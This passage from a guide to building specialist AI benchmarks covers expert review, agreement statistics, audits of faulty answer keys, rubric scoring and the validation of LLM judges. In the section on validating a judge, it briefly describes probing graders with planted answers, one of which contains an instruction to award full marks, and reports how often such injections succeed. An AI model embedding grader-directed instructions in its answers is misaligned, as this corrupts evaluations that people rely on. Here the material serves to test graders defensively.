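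### When competent experts differ

Experts often disagree because the question leaves something out, in which case the builder should fix the question. Writing out the formula removes the factor of four in the CritPt problem. FrontierFinance asks for the "top 10" quantum computing companies without saying what "top" means. Asking for the ten largest by market value on a given date would give the question one answer.

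Experts sometimes agree about the facts but not about the label. In PubMedQA, each question is whether the summary of a medical study supports a claim, and the answer must be yes, no or maybe. Experts can reasonably label a cautious finding either "yes" or "maybe". The builder could accept both labels for such an item or leave it out.

Other disagreements are about professional judgement. DAYJOB: Tax requires the model to warn Anna about a deadline she didn't ask about. The builder could separately ask five tax advisers what they would tell her. If four or five mention the deadline, the warning is a fair requirement. If two do, it could earn extra credit, but leaving it out shouldn't count as an error.

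A vote is a poor way to settle a matter of fact, because the only expert who has read the new guideline may be outvoted. If nobody can find a text or a calculation that settles a question, it can go into a separate set. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 689 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and labels each with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

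### A review procedure

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on a new language model from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes how the company built test sets in medicine and law. Specialists looked for factual errors in several models' answers to questions on topics that users ask about, and wrote test questions based on those errors. A second specialist answered each question without seeing the author's answer, and a third reviewed the disagreements. This led to corrections in about 20% of cases, often because a condition was missing or the wording was ambiguous.

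A fuller version could run as follows. Steps 3 to 5 are close to Yandex's method, and the others are additions.

1. Choose people who do the work in question. An engineer who plans wells may not be the right person to check a question about cementing. Ansari and colleagues let their reviewers skip up to 15 questions outside their expertise.
2. The author writes the question, the answer, the source and the acceptable range.
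3. A second expert receives exactly what a model would receive, answers in writing and notes any assumption they had to make.
4. A coordinator compares the answers. If they match but rest on different assumptions, the question still needs work.
5. A third expert sees both answers without names and decides whether the author was wrong, the second expert was wrong, the question lacks a condition, or both answers are defensible.
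6. If the wording changes, someone who has never seen the question answers the new version.
7. The builder keeps all the original answers and publishes how often the first two experts agreed.

The second expert works without the answer key because it is easier to accept a plausible solution than to find the mistake in it. Ansari and colleagues similarly required reviewers on two of their benchmarks to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

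Two experts who work blind can still make the same mistake. If each gets 10% of the questions wrong, their errors are independent, and they give the same wrong answer in half of the cases where both are wrong, only 0.5% of the reference answers will be wrong without anyone noticing. BIRD's annotators worked double-blind, with an expert review afterwards, yet an audit found faults in about half of a sample. This was partly because the annotators relied on the same notes. For a database of Californian schools, the notes marked the column that separates schools from school districts as not useful, so several reference queries ignored it. At least one reviewer should work from the original data or standard, without the team's notes.

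### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict. It flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two people who nearly always say "sound" will agree most of the time even if neither looks closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

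$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two petroleum engineers each check the same 100 answer keys.

| | Second engineer: sound | Second engineer: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer: sound | 80 | 10 |
| First engineer: faulty | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 keys, so $p_o$ is 0.85. The first engineer says "sound" 90% of the time and the second 85%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "sound" on $0.90 \times 0.85 = 76.5\%$ of the keys and "faulty" on $0.10 \times 0.15 = 1.5\%$, so $p_e$ is 0.78. Kappa is then $0.07/0.22$, or 0.32. It is this low because the engineers agree on only 5 of the 20 keys that at least one of them called faulty. If each engineer had split their verdicts evenly and they still agreed on 85% of the keys, kappa would be 0.70.

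A low kappa doesn't show which annotator is wrong. Annotators can also have a high kappa and still be wrong, as BIRD's could if they agreed on the same miscount of schools. Kappa is also meant for a fixed list of categories. For open answers, such as mud densities, the builder can report the share of items on which the two experts' answers were within the accepted range of each other.

### What the audits found

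The Agentic Analyst audited three finance benchmarks. Researchers at the University of Illinois checked two sets of database questions, and Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, had physicists check six physics benchmarks. These are the shares of questions in which they found a fault:

| Benchmark | Questions audited | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| FinRetrieval | 500 | 2.2% |
| BigFinanceBench | the public ones | 12% |
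| FrontierFinance | 220 | 74% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 52.8% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 62.8% or 66.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark (physics of materials) | 50 | 60% |
| CritPt | 56 | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 of 202 | at least 43% of the 202 |

The figures measure slightly different things. In some audits a fault is a wrong number, while in others it can be an ambiguous question or one bad criterion among fifty.

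### Finance

*The Agentic Analyst* doesn't explain how it reached the figures for FinRetrieval and BigFinanceBench, but it does describe the kinds of fault. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find a particular number in a financial database. The faults there were clerical, such as transposed digits and a decimal comma read as a decimal point. A rate of 2.2% means 11 wrong reference answers in 500, which can still matter when scores are high. Claude Opus scored 90.8% when it could query the data directly, so if all 11 counted against it, they made up about a quarter of its errors.

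BigFinanceBench comes from Rogo, which says that people who do this kind of financial work wrote the questions. The faults in its reference answers were errors of analysis. Some answers contradicted their own inputs, and in one, a fund's managers received a share of profits larger than the fund's total profit.

For FrontierFinance, the analyst read all 220 questions and answer keys, then reviewed them again with several language models. The review found 163 faulty keys, 75 of them so faulty that a correct answer would fail. One requires the model to say that two makers of cash machines hold 27% and 32% of a $25.29 billion market. Those shares imply combined revenue of about $15 billion, but the same key gives each company's revenue as $2.6 billion.

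A competitor of Samaya wrote the audit and therefore tested its verdicts. Language models playing a prosecutor, a defender and a judge reviewed 73 answer keys the audit had judged faulty and 20 that appeared sound, without being told which were which. The judge found a problem in 67 of the 73 in a run with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in all 73 in a run with Claude Opus 5. In both runs, it also found problems in 5 of the 20 that appeared sound. The models' agreement is good evidence that most of the 73 keys are flawed.

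The evidence about how serious the faults are is much weaker. GPT judged that 54 of the 73 would make a correct answer fail, and Claude judged that 29 would. They agreed on 26 that would and 16 that would not, or 42 of 73 (58%). Chance alone would give 45%, and kappa is 0.23. When the analyst reran 20 cases, Claude repeated 19 of its decisions and GPT repeated 11, hardly better than a coin toss. The count of 75 fatal keys should be read as one person's estimate.

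### Database queries

In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues found faults in 52.8% of the BIRD questions and 66.1% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of the public benchmark that Chen and colleagues compared with BEAVER. Jin and Zhu (2026) give a longer account of the same work in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, where the figure for Spider 2.0-Snow is 62.8%, or four fewer faulty questions. Spider's developers have since updated their reference queries.

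An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 first ran test queries on the database to check whether each reference query did what its question asked. Two researchers independently checked every case the agent flagged, and all four researchers discussed the cases on which the two disagreed. They confirmed 83% of the agent's reports on BIRD and 89% on Spider. They then looked for similar faults in other questions about the same databases, and added the faults an earlier human audit had found in BIRD.

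Misunderstanding the data was the most common fault, present in about 58% of the faulty questions in each benchmark. For instance, annotators who knew little about Formula 1 wrote queries that left out drivers marked "+1 Lap", who had finished one lap behind the winner. Someone who follows motor racing would probably have noticed the mistake, but knowing the query language didn't help.

### Physics

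Ansari and colleagues suspected the benchmarks were flawed because physicists found the models more useful than the scores implied. On four of the six benchmarks, reviewers examined only the questions GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and decided whether the question or answer key, the grading program, or the model was at fault. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, they attributed only four of the 152 failures to the model. They traced 57 to faulty questions or keys and 91 to graders that rejected correct answers.

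The reviewers of these four benchmarks were PhD students. They saw an AI-written preliminary review along with the question, the answer key and the model's response, which may have biased them towards the model and made them more likely to agree with each other. Of the 196 questions that two people reviewed, they agreed on 140 (71%), and a third review settled the rest. The paper gives no kappa, but it would be about 0.46 if both reviewers used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final results (57%, 38% and 5%).

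The main result still holds. In nine of the reviewers' disagreements on the three public-source benchmarks, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. Counting all nine as model mistakes, along with the four confirmed ones, gives at most 13 in 152.

The corrected scores deserve more caution. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the team removed 86 faulty questions. All 86 were among the 98 that the model had failed in every one of up to five attempts. Nobody checked the answer keys for the 104 questions it had answered correctly at least once, which make up most of the 116 that remained. Some of those keys may be wrong in a way that happened to match the model's answer.

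On CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether the model had passed or failed, and repaired 29 of the 30 faulty ones instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. This is better evidence that the benchmark had understated the model's ability. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 problem statements in CritPt, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

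### Humanity's Last Exam

A 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, cited by Ansari and colleagues, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, later reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed without changes. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs to the rest, and a final review accepted 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 form the uncertain set.

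The 1,143 figure includes faults such as gaps in a worked solution, which need not affect the score, so it isn't a count of wrong answers. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points overall on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong. If their scores on the other questions hardly changed, questions with a wrong statement or answer make up roughly a quarter of the exam.

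A non-expert could find some of the faults. The answer to one question is a ratio of two positive numbers, but the answer key gives $-\sqrt{2}$. The author used the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line.

### When errors change a ranking

Wrong keys can also change the order of the models. When Jin and colleagues corrected the BIRD keys and retested five leading systems, some moved by up to three places. Jin and Zhu corrected the 48 faulty questions in a random sample of 100 and retested 16 systems, which moved five places on average and nine at most. The top system fell to seventh, and CHESS rose from seventh to tie for first as its score went from 62% to 81%. The small sample doesn't explain these changes, because before correction the 100 questions ranked the systems much as the full set of 1,534 did (Spearman's $\rho$ = 0.85). The order after correction had a correlation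 of only 0.32 with the order before.

A medical audit from November 2026 had a different result. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the answer keys of the 107 questions that every model missed and the 445 on which the four best models disagreed. It judged 125 of these keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Removing those 125 questions did not change the order of the twelve models.

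A little algebra shows how both results can be right. Let $f$ be the share of faulty questions, $d_s$ one model's lead over another on the sound questions, and $d_f$ its lead on the faulty ones, as marked. The lead on the whole benchmark is

$$(1-f)\,d_s + f\,d_f$$

Suppose the better model leads by 5 points on the sound questions. If 48% of the questions are faulty, as in the BIRD sample, the other model scores higher overall if it leads by more than 5.4 points on the faulty ones. If 2% are faulty, it would need to lead by more than 245 points, which is impossible.

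In the medical benchmark, close to 2% of the questions were doubtful and could have affected the ranking. All twelve models missed 65 of the 125 doubtful questions, which lowered every score by the same amount and so couldn't change the order. That left 60 questions out of 3,076. Qwen 3.7 Plus came first, 14 questions ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. Removing the 60 would have swapped the two models only if Qwen had got at least 15 more of those questions right than Luna.

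BIRD's reference answers contained many errors, which affected some systems more than others. Annotators often forgot the instruction that makes a query count each record only once. CHESS usually included it and lost marks for correct queries. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators in two queries, which were marked correct until the reference answers were fixed. A system trained on examples by the same annotators could easily pick up such habits. The corrected answers may also be biased, since an AI agent proposed many of the corrections and they could favour systems that write queries as it does.

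Seven Spider questions have a different kind of fault. Their reference queries remove quotation marks from the results, which the questions never ask for, so any system that follows the question fails. Such faults don't change the ranking of systems, but they shrink the gaps between their scores. If no system can answer half of a benchmark's questions, a true lead of 6 points shows up as 3, and the builder needs about twice as many questions to detect it.

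A few faulty questions can change the ranking when the leading models are nearly tied. About 5% of GSM8K's school maths problems are invalid, and Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second once those were revised. If 5% of questions are faulty and one model leads another by half a point on the valid ones, the weaker model can still rank higher by scoring more than 9.5 points better on the faulty ones.

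The medical result is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model, not a clinician, decided which answer keys were doubtful, and it examined only 552 of the 3,076 questions. The twelve models also differ widely in ability, so most of their ranking was never likely to change. Finally, the medical study removed questions, while the database researchers corrected their keys, which has a larger effect. If a wrong key gave a point to one model and denied it to another, removing the question erases the one-point difference, while correcting the key reverses it.

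### Flagging suspect items

Reviewing every question twice is expensive, so some builders let the models' results point to the questions most in need of review. Truong and colleagues start from the usual practice of summing up a model with one average score. If one ability really lies behind all the results, a model with ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - z_j)}}$$

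where $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. Greater ability then improves the chances on every question. A question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong doesn't fit, and the reason may be a wrong key.

One of their signals is the correlation between the results on a question, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the models' total scores. Here are invented results for six models on three questions:

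| Model | Total score | Hard but sound | Wrong key | Sound but specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with total | | +0.57 | −0.92 | −0.41 |

The method flags the question with the wrong key but not the hard question, because the best model got the hard one right. However, it also flags the specialised question, which only model E could answer, perhaps because E had extra training in that field. MechGPT had a similar profile on MechBench, where it lost to a larger general model on the standard questions but beat it on the challenge questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that questions drawing on very different abilities can produce negative correlations without being faulty. Domain benchmarks are especially prone to this problem,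 because they exist partly to find abilities that a general score misses.

Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in at most 84% of the questions that the method flagged. An earlier review of GSM8K had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The method found these questions faster than simpler techniques did, but no single signal found them all.

A correlation also can't be computed for a question that every model misses, because the results don't vary, but agreement on a wrong answer can still be a clue. At least eight of twelve models gave the same wrong answer to 94 of the 107 medical questions that all twelve missed, which suggests either a wrong key or a shared mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 65 of the 107 keys (61%) as doubtful, compared with 13% of the keys to questions on which the leading models disagreed. Deleting all 107 questions would have removed 42 whose keys it accepted.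 In AusClinBench, most models gave the same outdated vaccine recommendation, so a rule that trusted the majority would have deleted a correct and useful question.

*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a bioengineering benchmark from 22 research groups, used a simple rule to flag questions for expert review. After testing the models, the team pooled 40 multiple-choice questions with the highest and lowest accuracy. Experts from other groups reviewed them without knowing which had high or low accuracy. They marked 21 for revision or removal, and the team reported results on the remaining 359 of 380. Nobody re-reviewed the other 340 in this audit. If only 5% of those are faulty, 17 bad questions remain. Adding 20 randomly chosen questions to the pool would have given an estimate of that rate and shown whether questions with extreme accuracy are more likely to be faulty.

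Whatever method flags the questions, reviewers should receive the flagged ones mixed with random ones, answer them all before seeing the key, and learn the models' results only afterwards. A flagged question should be removed from the benchmark only if a reviewer can name a fault that nobody can repair.

The questions that remain after such a review are often the most informative. After their corrections, Ansari and colleagues still had 45 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. One is about where the fragments of a projectile land after it explodes in flight. In all four attempts, the model reasoned from the fragments' common centre of mass, which doesn't work when the fragments land at different times.

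## Scoring specialist answers

A grader can mark down a correct answer to a sound question, as Ansari and colleagues found in several physics benchmarks. Scoring also gets harder as answers become more open-ended. A short program can check a pressure value, but judging a well plan takes a drilling expert, and two experts may disagree. Benchmark builders therefore do best with the simplest scoring method that recognises every acceptable answer.

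### Numbers with units and tolerances

For a numerical answer, a program extracts the number, converts its units and compares it with the reference answer. The mud pressure in the slanted well is 35.3 megapascals, but 353 bar and 5,122 pounds per square inch are equally correct. The program accepts an answer $a$ if its relative distance from the reference answer $r$ is within a tolerance $t$:

$$\frac{|a-r|}{|r|} \le t$$

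The tolerance has to allow for rounding without accepting mistakes. The crew dealing with the kick needs a mud density of 1,302 kilograms per cubic metre, and a model that uses the length of the hole instead of its depth gets 1,276. That is 2% too low, so a tolerance of 3% would accept it. The builder can avoid the problem by asking how much denser the mud must become. The right answer is then 102 and the mistake gives 76, so even a tolerance of 10% would reject the mistake.

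*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, asks questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and accepts a range of answers for most calculated figures. In a question about a company takeover, the target's tax for the base year is $98 million, and any answer from $93 million to $103 million earns the point. A model that did not deduct depreciation would get $105 million and lose the point.

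Matching costs almost nothing per answer. But it checks only the final result, so an answer with two errors that cancel out gets full marks. It also scores answers written in words poorly unless the model chooses from a fixed list.

### Checks by program

When the answer is a mechanism or a piece of code, a program can test whether it works, as MechBench's scoring program does, and accept any design that passes. An engineer has to write and test such a checker only once, and each later use takes little effort.

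Programs can score only part of office work. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) combines programs with judged criteria on 406 tasks from simulated companies. One task is to compare two ways to hold a workpiece during machining, in a workbook with calculation code. A program could test whether the code reproduces the workbook's figures, but deciding whether the clamping is mechanically plausible takes judgement.

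### Writing a rubric

A rubric breaks that judgement into smaller decisions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade a response on several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, from atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no statement. Most specialist benchmarks now use atomic rubrics.

OpenAI's HealthBench set the pattern. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten for each. A criterion's weight runs from −10 to +10, with negative weights for things that a good response must not contain. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the response scores

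$$\frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

Suppose a rubric for the kick gives 10 points for the right mud density, 5 for explaining the safety margin and 3 for rechecking the pressure, and deducts 9 for advice to open the well before the new mud is ready. A response that gives the right density and explains the margin earns 15 of 18 points, or 83%. If it also includes the dangerous advice, it earns 33%, whereas under IndustryBench's safety rule it would score zero.

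*PRBench*, from Scale AI (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to finance and law, with 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. The writer of each criterion first places it on one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then picks a number within that level's range. Each criterion must be correct, test one thing, have an answer that most readers would agree on, and contain everything the grader needs to know. Together, the criteria must cover a perfect response without overlapping. One negative criterion penalises any discussion of a section of American tax law that doesn't apply to the case.

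An independent expert then accepted 93.9% of the criteria, which leaves about one disputed criterion per question. The true number of disputed criteria may be higher, since this expert judged finished criteria and didn't write any independently.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how much effort this work takes. The benchmark, from Nvidia, has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. For each task, a specialist wrote the question and 15 to 60 criteria, justified every criterion, and marked three models' responses. This took 10 to 20 hours per task, and reviewers still sent 41.4% of the criteria back for improvement at some stage.

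A rubric can only give credit for points its author thought of. One finance task asks how an international vaccine fund raised money on the capital markets, and a criterion gives credit for saying that a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. An excellent memo could omit that point and get no credit for a better one that the rubric's author missed.

### Removing faulty criteria

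Experts usually get the answer right, Shaik and colleagues found, but need several attempts to write criteria that a grader can apply. Their 120 expert-level questions have 5,414 criteria, about 45 each, and every rubric went through a loop:

1. A language model flags criteria that seem to have one of eight faults and explains each flag.
2. A specialist reads each flagged criterion and keeps, rewrites, splits, merges or deletes it.
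3. Another reviewer runs the automatic check again on the revised rubric and resolves the remaining flags.

Most rubrics needed two or three rounds. These are the faults, with examples from the benchmark:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Two criteria credit the same security standard | Keep one |
| Compound | One criterion demands two reasons why injecting CO₂ into oil fields removes little carbon | Split it |
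| Needlessly separate | One criterion covers untrusted devices, another unmanaged ones, with the same restriction | Merge them |
| Ambiguous | Downloads should be blocked | Say which downloads, on which devices |
| Too broad | The board's structure can limit the chief executive's power | Name the structure and how it does so |
| About form | The response opens with an introductory paragraph | Delete it |
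| Repeats the question | The board has three members, as the question already says | Delete it |
| Demands one example | A goal of raising a rate from 18% to 35% in five years | Accept any concrete, measurable goal |

Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them. A duplicate criterion awards credit twice for the same point, while a compound criterion gives no credit to a response that meets only half of it.

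None of the eight is a factual error, so the loop could pass a clearly worded criterion that contains the wrong mud density. The loop can therefore add to expert review of the answers but can't replace it. The specialists also read only the criteria that the model flagged, so checking a random sample of the others would show how many faults the model misses.

### From criteria to a score

In a long calculation, one early mistake can make a model fail many criteria. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a rule in German examination law that addresses this problem. Examiners may not count an error again in the steps that follow from it, so they judge those steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. A program can do the same for numbers. If a model gets a company's earnings wrong, the program recalculates the expected tax from the wrong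 earnings and compares the model's tax with that figure.

How points are combined can also change the ranking. On OfficeTown's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 met every required criterion 50.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 39.4%, but Terra had the higher average share of points earned, 76.1 to 67.5. Terra may suit an office where someone finishes every draft, while Claude is the better choice where drafts go straight to a client.

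Average scores also hide serious gaps. GPT-6 Astra earned 88.8% of the weight Wei and colleagues gave to critical requirements, but it missed at least one of those requirements in 84 of 404 tasks, about one in five.

### How well LLM judges agree with specialists

An LLM judge usually decides whether a response meets each criterion, because human marking is slow and expensive. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to mark one response against a rubric, which costs $10 to $79 at the study's rates of $125 to $1,000 an hour. Han and Kim (2026) paid $237 for 129,770 judgements by language models in *Agreement Without Alignment*, or about a fifth of a cent each.

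Most comparisons of such judges with specialists come from law. *BenGER* (2026) covers solutions to German legal cases, *LexRubric* (2026) covers Chinese consultations and exam answers, and *LP-Eval* (2026) covers short statements of legal principle. In *InsightPro* (2026), judges and experts rate research ideas. The studies use different measures of agreement, so figures can be compared only within a row.

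| Benchmark | Judge against experts | Expert against expert |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| LexRubric | 0.59 | not given |
| BenGER | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| LP-Eval | 0.91 and 0.93 | 0.94 |
| InsightPro | 0.59 | 0.57 |

BenGER's judge seems to agree with the experts much better than they agree with each other, but the comparison is unfair. The 0.76 is a correlation with the mean of three reviewers, and a mean is less noisy than one person's marks. If single reviewers correlate at $\rho$, a fourth reviewer's marks would correlate with the mean of the other three at

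$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1+2\rho)/3}}$$

For $\rho = 0.63$ this is 0.73. The judge therefore did about as well as one more lawyer, which is still a good result.

A judge can also look as good as an expert because the experts disagree. PRBench and ProfBench both score judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" verdicts, and the best judges got about 80 out of 100 on each. PRBench's experts scored 81 against one another, so the judges matched them. ProfBench's specialists agreed more closely when they re-marked 1,127 verdicts, scoring 0.91 on a version of kappa, compared with 0.59 in PRBench. ProfBench's judges therefore fell well short of a second specialist, despite scoring about the same as PRBench's.

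Agreement also varies by field. On ProfBench, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 90 in physics and 68 in chemistry. A chemical company would not have seen this difference in a single overall figure.

In LP-Eval, two of the three judges, including SaulLM, a model trained for legal work, gave every statement the top score. The third judge agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other, but its agreement fell to 0.85 when it gave an overall mark without following the rubric's steps. Nagl found the same elsewhere, and concludes that a task-specific rubric improves a judge's agreement with people more than anything else does. On four American law-school finals, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 without it.

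Even with a good rubric, a judge can give a high score to an answer that contains a fundamental mistake. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, a judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental mistakes. Deducting many points for each such mistake might have lowered the judge's scores, but nobody tested that.

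A benchmark builder who relies only on LLM judges can also miss disagreement among experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. They all largely agreed where the marking rules were explicit. Where the rules didn't cover a point, the examiners split between two reasonable readings. Nagl counted 22 judges that followed or came close to the majority's reading and none that reproduced the minority's.

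### Validating a judge

A judge's scores are usable only after specialists have marked a sample of the same responses without seeing those scores. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal work in China, had three experts grade responses to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. It then compared three candidate judges and kept the one whose scores correlated best with the experts'. The best of several candidates owes part of its lead to luck, so its agreement with the experts needs to be measured again on a second sample. *Xpertbench* (2026) shows its judge examples that experts have marked, so the judge has to be tested on different ones.

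The sample should include responses from every kind of model on the leaderboard, because a judge may be harder on some than on others. Wang and colleagues compared judges' marks with specialists' marks for responses by three models. As a judge, GPT-4.1 scored all three 4.6 to 5.5 points too high, which hardly affects their order. Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning, scored DeepSeek-R1 5.2 points too low and Grok 4 10.2 points too low, so the two would have appeared 5 points apart even if they were equally good.

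The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their rate. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. As a result, the judge found 62% of the answers correct, while the raters found 72% correct.

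A builder who knows these rates can correct for them. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers and a share $u$ of the wrong ones, and marks a share $q$ of all answers correct, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-u}{s-u}$$

Here $s$ is 0.85, $u$ is 0.03 and $q$ is 0.62, which gives 0.72 again. The correction holds only for the model that supplied the answers. Many of GPT-4o's rejected answers were accurate but short on detail. Another model that is also 72% accurate might write fuller answers, and the judge might accept 95% of its correct ones. That model would appear to score 69%, 7 points ahead of GPT-4o, although the two are equally accurate.

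Planted responses can reveal weaknesses in a grader that a random sample misses. Useful planted responses are a correct answer padded to twice its length, a fluent answer with a fatal mistake, a correct answer reached by an unusual route, and an answer that contains an instruction to award full marks. Nagl reports that such hidden instructions worked 56.9% of the time on average in one study of rubric-based graders.

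Some builders check their judges only against other judges. Shaik and colleagues use a majority vote of three models and report how often the models agree, but they acknowledge that they haven't compared the votes with human marks and that the models may share a bias. Han and Kim's experiment shows why the comparison with human marks matters. They had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another (by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but no more with the human experts. On verdicts from HealthBench's physicians, the rewriting improved neither kind of agreement.

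Physicians are an imperfect standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements were ties. Differences between physicians and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation in their disagreement unexplained. A builder who wants to know whether a judge is wrong or the case is unclear needs at least three experts per response.

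### Blind comparison by experts

Experts can also grade without criteria. The graders in GDPval compared two responses, not knowing who wrote them, and picked the better one. This method captures qualities that are hard to list in advance, but it doesn't show why one response is better, and it measures only relative quality unless one of the responses comes from a professional.

Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers judge responses to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. For some tasks the lawyers marked the responses against an expert-written rubric, and for others they compared them in pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses to each task, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. The rankings from the paired comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rankings from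 the rubrics.

The gap is much smaller for single judgements. A lawyer's comparison favoured the supposedly better response 67% of the time, and the rubric scores did so 54% of the time. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels in a task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time, so pooled comparisons can rank the levels almost perfectly even though single ones are often wrong.

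Part of that signal was length, since the "excellent" responses were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which response was longer, and estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' preference beyond chance. Longer answers may be better in law, where quality often depends on covering the exceptions. But in about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, the rubrics gave two responses of different levels the same points. That may also have been right, because both responses may have contained what the client needed.

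Comparing two responses took a median of 1.9 minutes, less than half as long as marking one against the rubric. That advantage shrinks as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems, so ten systems form 45 pairs. With six or more systems, comparing every pair takes longer than marking each response once. Rating methods such as Elo need only some of the pairs, but have a wider margin of error.

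### What a wrong answer costs

However the answers are graded, benchmark builders usually score a system by counting its right answers. This ranks a system that gets 80% of questions right and 20% wrong above one that gets 72% right, gets 3% wrong and declines to answer 25%.

Now let a declined question cost 1 unit, for the time someone spends answering it instead, and let a wrong answer cost $c$ units. Over 100 questions, A costs $20c$ and B costs $25+3c$, so B is cheaper when

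$$c > \frac{25}{17} \approx 1.5$$

| Cost of a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 |
| 20 | 400 | 85 |

Critics can fairly object that the weight $c$ is arbitrary. The builder doesn't know how much harm a mistake does to each user, some mistakes within one benchmark are far more harmful than others, and a vendor with a cautious model could pick the weight that ranks its model first.

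But plain accuracy also sets a weight. It treats a declined question as being as bad as a wrong answer, so $c$ is 1. In most jobs a wrong answer is worse, because whoever discovers it still has to do the work and also has to undo whatever followed from the mistake. A weight of 1 also rewards guessing. To minimize its expected penalty, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $1 - 1/c$. That threshold is 80% when a wrong answer is penalized five times as heavily as a declined one, and zero when the penalties are equal.

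Users also don't need an exact figure. To choose between A and B, they only need to decide whether a wrong answer is more or less than 1.5 times as bad as a declined one, and for a mud density the answer is obvious. The objection is stronger when the break-even point is within the range users find plausible. If two systems score equally when a wrong answer counts as 8 times as bad as a declined one, and a company's engineers put the figure anywhere between 3 and 20, no single score can settle the choice. The builder can then publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, as AusClinBench does, and let each user choose the weight.

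A can also be the better choice. If a specialist checks every answer and catches every mistake, A requires 100 checks and 20 jobs done by hand, while B requires 75 checks and 28 jobs. B then takes less of the specialist's time only if a check takes more than 32% as long as a job. In GDPval, a check took 109 minutes and the average job 404, or 27%, so A would be slightly faster.

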